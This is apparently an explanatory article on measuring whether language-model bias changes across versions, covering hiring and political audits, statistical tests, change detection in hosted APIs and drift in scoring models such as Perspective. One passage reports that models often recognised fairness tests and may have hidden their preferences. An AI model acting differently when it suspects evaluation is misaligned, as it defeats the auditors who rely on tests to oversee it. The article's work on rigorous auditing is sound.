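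The researchers accessed the models through Together AI, OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, but do not state which service they used for each model, so readers cannot check whether a host's settings affected a particular result. Something does seem to have gone wrong with the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b, which approved 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same advertisements and instructions. The researchers do not explain this 32-point difference, which is more than ten times the largest racial gap in the study. Pairing partly protects the comparison between names, since both candidates in a pair should have faced the same conditions, but it is doubtful that the two tests measured the same system.

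Gao and colleagues also trace changes within model families, but the models they compare differ in size. Their OpenAI series goes from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI sold as smaller versions of its main models. In Meta's Llama family, the gap in favour of Black names shrank from 3.01 points to 0.16 in four months, but the first model had 8 billion parameters and the second had 70 billion, so size could explain the difference as well as age could.

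The two Claude Haiku models are a better match, because Haiku is Anthropic's name for its small models. The gap in favour of women fell from 5.80 points to 0.41, which is far too large a change to be chance. This is strong evidence that the gender bias shrank within this family, whichever Haiku the second model was. The gap in favour of Black names went from 0.35 to 0.70 points, but the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no good evidence that the racial bias changed.

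Earlier audits do not settle the matter. Gaebler and colleagues, whose results leaned towards women and non-White candidates, also tested a GPT-3.5 snapshot, but they asked for ratings rather than a yes or no. The form of the question can greatly affect the measured bias. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two CVs, swapping the names between them, and the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When the same models rated each CV alone, women's average advantage was negligible. An auditor who used paired choices one year and separate ratings the next could easily report that a bias had disappeared from a model that had not changed.

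Gao and colleagues found that, under one set of instructions, one older OpenAI model favoured White and male candidates and none of the newer models clearly did. Their results don't support the broader conclusion they draw. The newer models' racial gaps are mostly under 2 points, so they can be reconciled with Vohra and Ravikiran's null results. Researchers would need to test several models from 2023 to establish a change between generations. Open-weight models of that age still exist and could be given the same test.

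### Political leanings across versions

Researchers have tracked political bias across more model versions than hiring bias. In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) ran the Political Compass Test 100 times on each of two dated snapshots from March 2023. Respondents must agree or disagree, strongly or otherwise, with 62 statements. They receive an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10. Negative scores mean left-wing on the economic scale and libertarian on the social one.

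GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on economics and −6.07 on social questions, while GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73. If one run from each model were chosen at random, GPT-4 would score further right on economics about 91% of the time. Still, both models were clearly left-libertarian, and Weber and colleagues call the reduction in bias negligible.

Part of the shift may have come from milder answers. GPT-3.5 chose a "strongly" option for 31% of its answers and GPT-4 for only 3%. A model that agrees with the same statements but less strongly will move towards the centre of the compass, so the average score cannot distinguish milder answers from different opinions.

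Later work found movement in the same direction. *"Turning right"?* (2025) compared snapshots of ChatGPT's models in over 3,000 runs of a political test. According to ZME Science, the November 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored to the right of the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though still on the liberal side. Scores therefore shifted between two snapshots with the same product name. Aksoy and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2024 comparison, extended the series to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Newer models appeared less left-leaning across 4,000 generated answers, although on personality tests they still resembled people with progressive views.

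Comparing a few snapshots shows that versions differ, but not how the models changed in between. *Changing Tunes* (2026) put 200 political questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The answers were mostly neutral and drifted slightly to the right. The shifts often coincided with new releases, and the models hedged more over time. Cen and colleagues queried twelve models almost daily for their *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025). Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, summarises their findings as a mixture of gradual drift and abrupt steps, some of which matched no known update.

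### Changes that an average conceals

A model's average political position can stay almost the same between versions while the model changes which users it agrees with. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared xAI's Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 scored the replies from 0 (strongly against legal abortion) to 10 (strongly in favour).

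The two versions have similar averages, 5.10 and 4.72, if a refusal counts as a neutral 5, but the answers that took a position were very different. Grok 3's answers matched the user's politics, averaging 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3's answers still matched the politics of strongly conservative users, averaging 0.83, but liberal users got answers between 3.9 and 4.7.

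The versions also differed in whom they answered. Grok 3 rarely took a position until the user had pressed twice, and then did so mostly for liberals. Grok 4.3 took positions from the first question and answered conservatives more often than Grok 3 had. Since both versions refused most of the time, the averages for some groups are based on few answers. Timoneda adds that Grok 3 can no longer be queried, so the comparison was possible only because the February conversations had been saved.

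Chat products also change in this way without a new model name. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations twice a day to score 40 actions by American presidents from −5 (very harmful to the country in the long run) to +5 (very beneficial). Two runs on the same day typically differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points per action. Three changes stood out from this same-day variation.

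The largest change came when Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service on 27 September. The only sign on the screen that day was a renamed privacy option. The average strength of the scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the model's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5. Both stayed low for the rest of the month.

Claude Opus 5 changed only temporarily, giving many more scores of zero on five days between 15 and 21 September. At its highest effort setting, 14% of scores were zero on those days, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Opus 5 returned to its usual level on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev found no documented cause. An auditor who tested Opus 5 that week would have described it as considerably more neutral than it was for the rest of the month.

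On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave a different date for the end of its training data and rated a set of 15 proposed reforms as less beneficial (3.41 out of 5 instead of 3.67). Its scores for presidents' actions barely changed on those days. Whether an auditor detected the change would therefore have depended on which questions they asked.

Despite these changes, all five configurations ranked the Obama administration highest on average over the month, followed by Biden's, Trump's first and Trump's second. Scores generally differed more between companies' chatbots than they changed over 25 days within the same chatbot, except at Mistral.

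### Existence, sign, size and form

The comparisons differ in what moved, and in how much evidence there is that it did.

| Comparison | What moved | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 after a year (Facchini) | Size of the elite preference; possibly the existence of the French-name preference | Good for the overall pattern, weak for each effect |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and its successor (Facchini) | Size and form: from amounts to funding decisions | Good, though the tests were a year apart |
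| GPT-3.5 Turbo and later models (Gao and colleagues) | Sign of the racial and gender gaps | Good for this one model, weak for its generation |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (Weber and colleagues) | Size of the left-libertarian lean, and strength of wording | Good |
| Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 (Timoneda) | Form: which users the model answered and agreed with | Fairly good, but with few answers in some groups |
| Mistral's chat service (Vasilyev) | Size: milder scores and lower confidence | Good |

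The size of the measured bias changed most often, so an old figure such as "€16,950 more for elite founders" is a poor guide to a current model, even where the direction of the bias is the same. Changes in the form a bias takes are the easiest to miss. An auditor could detect DeepSeek's only by recording the funding decision as well as the amount, and Grok's only by varying the user and counting refusals.

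## How can an auditor tell a changed model from noise or a changed test?

Suppose the auditor in the invented example repeats the audit a year later, with the same model name and 1,000 new pairs of applications. The first audit found a gap of 2.0 percentage points in favour of group A. This time the model invites only the A version in 45 pairs and only the B version in 55:

gap = (45 − 55)/1,000 = −0.010, or −1.0 point.

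The standard error is about 1.0 point, as before. The first gap was just large enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the second is not, but this doesn't show that the bias has gone, because neither result tests whether the gap has changed. If the repeat had found 58 pairs against 42, the gap would have been 1.6 points, which is not significant on its own but is almost the same as the first gap. If it had found 90 against 10, both gaps would have been significant, although the second would have been four times as large as the first.

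To test for a change, the auditor has to compare the two gaps directly. They differ by 3.0 points. When two audits are independent, the squares of their standard errors add up:

standard error of the change = √(1.0² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.41 points

z = 3.0/1.41 ≈ 2.1

If nothing had changed, a z at least this far from zero would occur about 3% of the time. This is moderate evidence of a change, provided the standard errors are right.

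### Noise that shifts a whole run

The standard errors above allow for the choice of applications and for chance in the individual answers. They don't allow for anything that shifts all the answers in a run together, such as the particular servers that handled the requests that day. Suppose this part of the run-to-run noise typically moves the gap by 0.8 points in each audit. Then

standard error of the change = √(1.0² + 1.0² + 0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.81 points

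and z falls to about 1.7. An unchanged model would produce such a result about one time in ten, so the evidence is now weak.

An auditor can estimate this noise by repeating the audit when the model has presumably not changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test. Kaplan tested 40 configurations of two small open-weight models, some of them finetuned, with 180 questions about whether a model would take more money, access or influence than its task needed. Each configuration answered every question twice. The two rounds typically differed by about 3 points, even though nothing had changed. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number of false alarms expected from a 5% test.

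Repeats on the same day can miss some of the noise, because they may reach the same servers. When Kaplan ran one unmodified model on different server instances, the results varied by up to about 3 points. An auditor of a closed model can't choose the server, so spreading the repeats over several days is safer. But the provider may change something in the meantime, as Anthropic may have done in the five weeks between Facchini's tests of Claude.

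An auditor can also use the null test to work out how large a change the audit could have detected. According to Kaplan, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of 2.8 standard errors. In the invented example, that is 2.8 × 1.81, or about 5 points. The largest racial gap that Gao, Jiang and Yan found in any of their 14 hiring models was 3.01 points. If a model lost a bias of that size completely, these two audits would probably not detect the change.

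Using more applications can't lower the smallest reliably detectable change below about 3.2 points, because the noise of 0.8 points per run would still leave a standard error of 1.13 points. To detect smaller changes, the auditor has to run the audit several times at each date and average the results. Four runs at each date would halve the run-to-run noise.

### The same applications and enough names

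It is usually better to reuse the old applications than to write new ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. For two audits with standard errors s1 and s2, the standard error of the change becomes

√(s1² + s2² − 2 × r × s1 × s2)

where r is the correlation between the two audits' scores on the same items. If the model tends to favour the same group on the same borderline applications in both years, r is positive and the error shrinks. With r = 0.5, the error in the invented example falls from 1.41 points to 1.0. Adding the run noise raises it to about 1.5, which gives a z of 2.0. Reusing the applications would thus have made the same 3-point change just significant.

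Clustering has the opposite effect. Many test items share something, such as a text passage or a name, and their scores tend to move together. For a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating every question as independent and 1.34 when allowing for the shared passages.

In a bias audit, the shared element is often the name. Suppose the 1,000 pairs use only 20 pairs of names, each on 50 applications. If the changes in scores for applications with the same names have a correlation of 0.02, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98. The standard error grows by about 40%, which would cancel the benefit of reusing the applications. As in Facchini's audit, more names would help but more applications would not. Repeating the analysis with each name left out in turn also helps. When Vohra and Ravikiran did this with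 their 40 pairs of first names and surnames, no main result moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations.

The auditor can also reduce noise by asking the model for several answers to each application. In an example by Miller, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Taking two answers per question instead of one then removes a third of the variance, and taking four removes half. Taking more can remove at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

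Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a cheaper way to get the same benefit, unless the researcher wants to study the model's behaviour at that temperature, because it can change the quantity being measured. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model invites the A version of an application 55% of the time and the B version 45% of the time, a gap of 10 points. At temperature 0 it would invite A every time and B never, a gap of 100 points. If the probabilities were 80% and 70%, it would invite both versions every time at temperature 0 and the gap would vanish. An auditor who can no longer use temperature 0 because the provider has removed the setting is therefore running a different test, and can't attribute a changed gap to the model.

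### Showing that a bias has stayed the same

Failing to find a change is weak evidence of stability if the audit was too small to find one. An equivalence test deals with this by reversing the burden of proof. The auditor decides beforehand how large a change would matter, say 2 points, and concludes that the bias is stable only if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely between −2 and +2. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method tests each side separately at the 5% level.)

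In the invented example, with new applications and run noise, the interval for the fall in the gap runs from about 0 to 6 points. The auditor cannot conclude at the 5% level that the bias changed, nor that it stayed the same. The auditor can accurately report that the gap may have fallen by as much as 6 points or hardly at all.

Comparing more than two versions raises the risk of a false alarm. Five versions make ten pairs, and ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows how to analyse any number of language models in a single statistical model that allows for shared questions, and then correct for the number of comparisons. With only two language models, the method gives the same answer as Miller's.

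### When the test changes the result

None of these calculations helps if the second audit differs from the first in a way the auditor has overlooked. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated how much the form of the question matters. An earlier study of charitable aid, Lukk's FairFund-Bench (2026), had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking requests side by side. If that were generally true, a change of format could reverse a measured bias, whereas in Rozado's CV test it only made a bias disappear.

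Vohra and Ravikiran therefore used three formats for their job, loan and medical cases: a rating from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision, and a ranking of four candidates. The reversal did not appear. In hiring, the difference between the rating and ranking results for Black applicants was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction either, so they had to show that their test could have detected a bias.

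Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to check whether their analysis would find them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Its estimates for disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 were also close, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They also ran equivalence tests, which in hiring ruled out a ranking penalty for Black applicants as large as 0.067 places, the biggest in the charity study. The lending and triage data were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their equivalence tests leave out variation between whole runs, so the limits are probably somewhat too narrow.

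Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 places in the rankings, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The data cannot establish that the position effect is really larger, but that effect is large enough to mislead an auditor whose second audit happens to list one group first more often than the original did. Randomizing or balancing the order prevents this.

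Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In a separate session, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what it had been for. When the request contained four applications that were identical except for the names, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. When the applications also varied in quality, they did so 2% of the time. The answers again depended on how the question was asked. Given a list of possible purposes, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the requests with varied applications, and for 74% of similar requests that contained no demographic comparison.

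The models gave all four candidates equal ranks whenever the applications were identical, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. They may have recognised the test and hidden their preferences, but equal ranks are also a sensible answer to equal applications. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. This matters for comparisons between versions, because if a newer version recognises tests more often and is more careful when it does, the measured bias could fall while the bias in ordinary use stays the same.

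In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) studied how wording and task affect eight models' responses to 200 statements about stereotypes. They asked each model whether it agreed with each statement, wording the question five ways without changing its meaning. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the answer changed at least once.

Much of that variation was ordinary noise. On a smaller set of statements, 10.5% of the answers changed across three different wordings, but 6.3% also changed across three identical requests. The difference, about 4 percentage points (interval 1 to 7.5), is the effect of wording. An auditor who reworded the questions without also repeating the original ones would have greatly overestimated this effect. Even so, the overall bias score of a single model varied by 5 to 14 points across the five wordings.

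The task had a larger effect on comparisons between models. Gan and colleagues turned the same 200 statements into four kinds of task, in the style of well-known bias tests. For nine of the 28 pairs of models, the one that looked more biased in one task looked less biased in another. Some of these pairs were nearly tied, but in five cases the reversal was clear.

They also simulated audits with a budget of 200 answers per model. Two audits of the same models differed by 14.4 points on average when each used one randomly chosen prompt template, but by only 2.6 points when each spread its answers at random over many templates and conditions. Two teams that each choose one prompt could easily report a large change in a model that has not changed. Keeping the original template avoids this problem, but the result then applies only to that template. It is probably best to choose a broad set of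 prompts at the start and reuse all of them.

### The prime-number dispute

The best-known study of a changing language model shows how a narrow test can mislead. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In the first version, they asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported, and many readers took this as proof that the model had got worse.

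In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. When they added 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, because its default guess was different. Its capability, what it can do with a suitable prompt, had not clearly changed, because neither version had really been testing the numbers for factors.

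Chen and colleagues then revised the study to include 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, and the June version labelled 98.7% of all the numbers composite. This seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the versions were equally bad, probably because the two teams used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with any factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, including many easy ones such as even numbers.

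The revised study also found that GPT-4 had changed in how it responded to instructions. Asking it to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but made almost no difference to the June version, which usually gave only an answer. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might still have led the June version to work through the problem.

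The objection about capability applies less to a bias audit, because the audit is meant to measure behaviour. If a model rejects more women when a recruiter uses a certain prompt, it matters little that another prompt would have produced fairer decisions. But one-sided questions are still a problem. Suppose an auditor sends only applications with Black names, and a new version says "no" more often to everyone. It will look as if the model has become more racist. A correspondence audit would reveal the mistake, because the approval rate for White names would fall too.

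### Detecting a change that nobody announced

The versions in the 2023 study had different dates in their names, which showed that they were different models. Researchers have also developed tests to detect when a model changes but its name doesn't. An auditor collects answers to a fixed set of prompts, then later runs the same prompts again and checks whether the new answers come from the same distribution.

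Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how similar the answers were, counting the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Their statistic, a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = (average similarity among old answers) + (average similarity among new answers) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new answers)

Suppose two old answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two new answers also match at 12, but an old and a new answer match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about the same and D would be near 0. To see how large D could get by chance, the auditor repeatedly splits all the answers at random into two groups and recalculates D. The p-value is the share of random splits in which D is at least 6.

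In simulations with 25 prompts, ten answers per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models whose text carried a hidden watermark, so it missed roughly a quarter of such changes. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (each a model as served by a particular host) for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven endpoints served text that differed detectably from that of the published weights.

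Researchers could compare hosted versions of Llama with the true model because its weights are public. For a closed model, the only possible reference is a set of earlier answers from the same service, which somebody must have saved before the change. *DiFR* (2025) describes another method, which ranks each answer from the API against many from a local copy of the model, so it cannot be used on closed models. *AgentProv* (2026) extends the comparison beyond text by applying the same kind of statistic to an AI agent's choice of tools.

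Token probabilities give a much cheaper test where the API returns them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x", requested one token of output and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values fluctuate slightly even if the model is unchanged, so the method averages each token's value over several requests and measures how far the averages have moved:

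S = average over all tokens of |mean log probability now − mean log probability before|

It then computes a p-value with the same shuffling procedure. The method works with such a short prompt because finetuning or quantization usually changes weights throughout the model, which shifts its probabilities even for unrelated text.

Many APIs return only text. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses "border inputs", short prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which the prompt always produces the same token.

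If a model answers a prompt with one of two equally likely tokens, 50 reference answers will almost certainly include both. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that three new answers are all the same is 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, so treating that as a sign of change would cause far too many false alarms. With ten new answers, the chance falls to 0.2%. To keep costs down, the researchers took three answers to each of five prompts. In their field test, they counted only differences that lasted at least four days.

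The next table compares how well these methods detect small changes that the researchers made to open-weight models. The AUC is the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The figures for border inputs come from a separate experiment with more models, so they are only roughly comparable with the other rows.

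| Method | What the API must provide | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature 0 | 0.90 | $2.20 |
| 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.670 | $146 |

Model Equality Testing did poorly here partly because the changes were so small. It had near-perfect power when Gao, Liang and Guestrin replaced one model with another from a different family.

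Both cheap methods have found suspected changes in real services. In the second half of 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and flagged 37 changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They flagged none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but Facchini found a change in GPT-4.1 during a year that fell mostly after their monitoring ended. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues used border inputs and found eight lasting changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days. The changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that one of the eight occurred when the company redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model.

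Most of the other cases are unconfirmed, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown. The researchers asked four companies about suspected changes, but two did not reply and two declined to give details.

These methods also depend on features that providers can withdraw. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned token probabilities. Border inputs work best at temperature 0, which Anthropic's newest API no longer accepts. The search for border inputs excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens, so it is unclear how well the method works on the most expensive closed models.

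Some services attach information to each answer that can help reveal a changed model. One example is the "system fingerprint", a code that identifies the configuration that produced the answer. Lin and colleagues recorded it throughout their conversations with gateways because it typically changes when the underlying model does. They also recorded how many tokens of the conversation the service had reused from its cache. Switching to another model resets the cache, so a sudden drop in reused tokens suggests a substitution. Neither sign requires extra tests, but both come from the company under investigation, which could omit or misreport them.

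All these comparisons need a record from before the change, and the best time to collect it is during the original audit. The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* (2026) proposes that authors whose main claims depend on a hosted model should publish a small set of probes and a script to rerun them. Before paying to repeat the whole study, a reader could then check cheaply whether the service still behaves as it did.

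### A changed model and a changed bias

A detected change may have nothing to do with bias. Log-probability tracking can detect a single step of finetuning, which would hardly affect most hiring decisions. In one of the 37 flagged cases, only the text of the tokens had changed, not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer. Larger statistical distances are not a reliable guide either. When Gao, Liang and Guestrin compared versions of the same model on programming tasks, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. None of these studies measured whether a demographic gap had also changed.

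A test can also miss a change that matters. A filter that reacts only to certain job applications will not affect the model's answer to the letter "x". The test's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan finetuned a model on medical advice, three quarters of which was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model gave acceptable answers to the questions about power and resources only 1.2 points less often than a model finetuned only on good advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the difference was 30 points. The experiment did not concern racial or gender bias, but an auditor who tests a model only at its default reasoning level could miss a change in the same way.

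An auditor should run the cheap probes and the bias test side by side. If both results shift in the same week while the applications and settings stay the same, the provider probably changed the service. If only the probe results shift, the auditor can report that the service changed and give a confidence interval for the change in bias. If only the bias result shifts, the auditor should first check for noise or a mistake in the test, then for a change the probes could not detect.

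## What happens when a proprietary model does the scoring?

A bias result can also shift while the audited model stays the same, because many audits use a second model to score the answers. A simple program can count the "yes" answers to job applications, but it can't reliably tell whether an essay insults a group or which side a reply takes on abortion. Someone has to read the text, and an audit may produce far more than people have time to read.

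The auditor writes a codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for difficult cases, and sends it with each answer to a scoring model. The model returns a label, or a number that the auditor converts to a label using a cut-off. The auditor then calculates the share of answers in each group that got a given label and compares the groups. *GPT as a measurement tool*, a paper on OpenAI's website, argues that this method can be cheaper, faster and easier to scale than human labelling.

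### How scoring errors change a rate

A scoring model can miss an insult or raise a false alarm. Its sensitivity is the share of truly insulting answers that it labels insulting. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it labels insulting. Together they determine what the auditor observes:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose 20% of the audited model's answers are insulting, and the scoring model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. The provider then updates the scoring model. The new version is less likely to label an answer insulting, with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a false-positive rate of 0.02.

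Before the update: 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.220, or 22.0%

After the update: 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.156, or 15.6%

The audited model has not changed, but the auditor would report that insults had fallen by more than a quarter. The update could make a worse model look better. If the true rate rose from 20% to 25%, the new scorer would report 19%, which is below the old figure of 22%. The auditor can avoid this mistake by also running the new scorer on last year's answers, if someone has saved them. The auditor would then compare 15.6% with 19% and see the rise.

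An auditor who knows the error rates can also solve the equation for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen described this correction for medical screening in 1978, and it has been standard since. It recovers 20% from either figure above if the auditor uses the error rates of the scorer that produced that figure. Applying the old scorer's error rates to the new scorer's figure gives (0.156 − 0.05)/0.85, or 12.5%.

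Keeping the scorer fixed does not fully solve the problem. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that error rates measured on one population may not hold for another, and each new version of the audited system gives the scorer different material to assess. If a newer chatbot insults people more subtly, an unchanged scorer may miss more of the insults.

### Errors that differ between groups

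If the scorer has the same error rates for both groups, the observed gap between them is smaller than the true gap but in the same direction. The observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity − false-positive rate), so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5 points before the update and 6.8 points after it.

Errors that differ by group are more dangerous. The table uses the original scorer, with the changes shown for group B.

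| Scorer's errors | True rate, A and B | Observed rate, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups | 20% and 30% | 22% and 30.5% |
| False-positive rate of 0.15 for B | 20% and 20% | 22% and 30% |
| Sensitivity of 0.60 for B | 20% and 30% | 22% and 21.5% |

The first two rows look almost the same to the auditor, although the groups really differ only in the first. In the third row, a real gap of 10 points has disappeared. An update that changed the scorer's errors for one group could therefore create or remove a bias in the published results even if the audited model stayed the same.

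### The Perspective API

Researchers have faced this problem longest with the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores short texts from 0 to 1 for "toxicity", which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to drive people out of a discussion. Jigsaw designed it for comment sections, but it soon became a standard way to test language models. According to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all used it to evaluate their models' output.

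Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time. It announced some updates to a mailing group but warned that it could not announce them all. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with the service.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had scored the sentences by September 2020 and split each one into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original continuation. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the prompts in February 2023, the number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% decrease, although those counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 the other way.

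They then rescored the saved output of the 37 models in HELM, a benchmark that adds new models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. This was in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of text scored as toxic changed for 13 models, in some cases only slightly. This produced 24 changes in rank, because a model also loses its place when another overtakes it. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so someone who used the ranking to pick the safest model would probably have made the same choice, but many comparisons further down the ranking were unreliable.

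The changes also affected research on making models less toxic. Researchers often score their own method with the current service and copy the scores of earlier methods from older papers. If the service has become more lenient, the new method gets an unfair advantage. The UDDIA technique had a worst-case toxicity of 33.2% when it was published and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. Yet it compared less well with other methods than before, because most of their scores had fallen too.

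Perspective's errors also differed between groups. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. In Jigsaw's own early tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because they named an identity. Later researchers found that the service flagged African-American English too often. It also scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

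An audit that used Perspective to compare a chatbot's answers about gay and straight people could therefore have measured Perspective's bias rather than the chatbot's. If Jigsaw later retrained Perspective to reduce that bias, the chatbot would seem to have become fairer. Outsiders could measure these disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who had labelled the training data. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so it would have missed an insult at the end of a long answer.

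Some developers also used Perspective to remove toxic text from their training data. If the service wrongly flagged harmless text in a dialect, the developer removed it, and the resulting model might work less well for speakers of that dialect. Testing the model with Perspective would not reveal this, because the test would contain the same error as the filter.

### The end of the service

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of the service. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool.

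After that date, nobody will be able to check a published Perspective score or score new text on the same scale. To find out whether a chatbot released in 2027 is more toxic than one tested in 2022, for example, a researcher would have to score both chatbots' answers with a different tool. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Their archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets. Researchers can use it as a fixed reference for old results and compare new scorers with it, but they cannot use it to score new models' answers.

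Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to build and govern a replacement, and they list ten requirements for it. Several would prevent the problems described above. Researchers should name the version of the tool behind every result, and others should be able to cite and reuse that version. The tool's developers should state what it measures and where that definition stops applying, and report its performance separately for each language. Outsiders should be able to inspect its weights, training data and labelling rules. The tool should also be independent of the companies whose models it evaluates, and have several funders so that no single funder can end it by leaving.

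Hartmann and colleagues found no existing classifier that meets even the first two requirements. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and inherits its definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free but uses a "latest" alias rather than a fixed version. Open-weight safety models such as Llama Guard take their definition of harm from the prompt, so the result depends on who writes it. For now, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers with clear versions. They also ask Jigsaw to release its model versions and labelling guidelines.

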